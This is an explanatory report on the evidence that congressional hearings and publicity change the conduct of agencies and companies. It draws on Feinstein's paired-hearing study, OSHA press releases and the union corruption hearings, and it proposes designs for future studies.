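Share prices reflect the profits investors expect, so they can fall when a company spends more on safety. On the day of a Senate hearing in 2017, Facebook told investors that it would hire 10,000 more people, partly to review advertisements and posts. Fortune (2017) reported that one analyst called the higher spending "highly unfortunate" but accepted that it made sense. If the shares had fallen on that news, an event study would have recorded harm to the company from a change that many senators wanted.

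A rise in the share price is as ambiguous as a fall. Investors may expect the company to become safer and avoid future lawsuits, or they may have concluded that Congress will not act. An event study also covers only a few days, while a new reporting system may take years to affect how many hazards employees report. Advertising can be an even more misleading measure, because a company may advertise more to avoid a more expensive change.

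### Studies of compliance and misconduct

No published study appears to have measured accidents, violations or misconduct across many companies before and after they testified to Congress. The closest evidence concerns government agencies. Feinstein collected 14,431 criticisms of federal agencies from inspectors general, government auditors and newspaper editorials, and checked whether Congress held a hearing on each subject within a year. He then looked at whether the same agency drew the same kind of criticism in the following year.

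Committees do not choose their subjects at random, so Feinstein paired each problem that received a hearing with one that did not. The two problems in each pair concerned the same subject in the same two-year Congress and were as alike as possible in press attention and political circumstances. Problems that received a hearing were 18.5% less likely to recur, which meant about 47 fewer recurring problems a year.

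This is the best statistical evidence that hearings can change an organisation's conduct, but it has limits. Auditors may stop reporting a problem because they have moved on to something else. Committees may also choose problems that agencies can easily fix, in ways the pairing did not capture. Congress also controls an agency's budget, which gives it power over the agency that it doesn't have over a private company.

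One of Feinstein's examples shows how pressure on an agency can reach companies. After faulty Firestone tyres killed more than 100 people, Congress passed a law in 2000 ordering the road-safety regulator to build a system for collecting manufacturers' data on accident claims. The regulator fell behind, and a House subcommittee criticised it at a hearing in early 2002. The regulator finished the first phase nine months later and used the system to order a recall in 2004. But members had also complained at the hearing about a late rule on tyre-pressure warnings. The regulator issued a weak version in June 2002, a court struck it down, and the regulator was still working on a replacement in September 2004.

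Publicity can improve companies' compliance when a regulator backs it. In 2009 the Occupational Safety and Health Administration began issuing a press release whenever it imposed a fine of at least $40,000. The economist Matthew Johnson found that one release could improve later compliance as much as 200 inspections would, according to Safety and Health Magazine's *‘Regulation by Shaming’*. Compliance also improved at nearby employers in the same industry. These releases described specific violations, and the agency could send inspectors back and impose more fines. A congressional committee can publicise violations but has no inspectors to send, so a hearing might well have a smaller effect.

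Publicity from Congress can also punish the wrong organisations. *The Imperfect Union* (Venturini, 2023) studied the Senate's televised hearings on corruption in labour unions between 1957 and 1960. In the early 1960s, unions became less likely to win workplace elections in counties where they had been strong before the hearings, but not significantly less likely in counties where the committee had investigated more local branches. Voter turnout also fell where unions had been strong, even in counties where the committee had investigated no local branch. Venturini's evidence suggests that the scandal damaged the reputation of the whole movement. The study doesn't measure whether corruption declined. If hearings affect companies in the same way, an honest competitor could lose customers while the company under investigation keeps most of its own.

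*Congress as Manager* examines whether oversight hearings between 1999 and 2011 affected federal employees' sense of autonomy and job satisfaction. The hypothesis was that the direction of the effect would depend on the content and tone of the oversight. A similar study of companies could ask employees before and after a hearing whether they feel safe reporting problems.

A study of accidents and violations would be practical in an industry with many workplaces and regular inspections, such as mining or meatpacking. Researchers could compare companies that Congress questioned after an accident with companies that had similar accidents but were not questioned, and follow both groups for several years. They would need the comparison group because a company that has just had its worst year will usually do better the next year anyway. There are too few makers of large airliners or frontier AI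 models for this approach, so evidence about those industries will have to come mainly from internal documents and detailed case comparisons.
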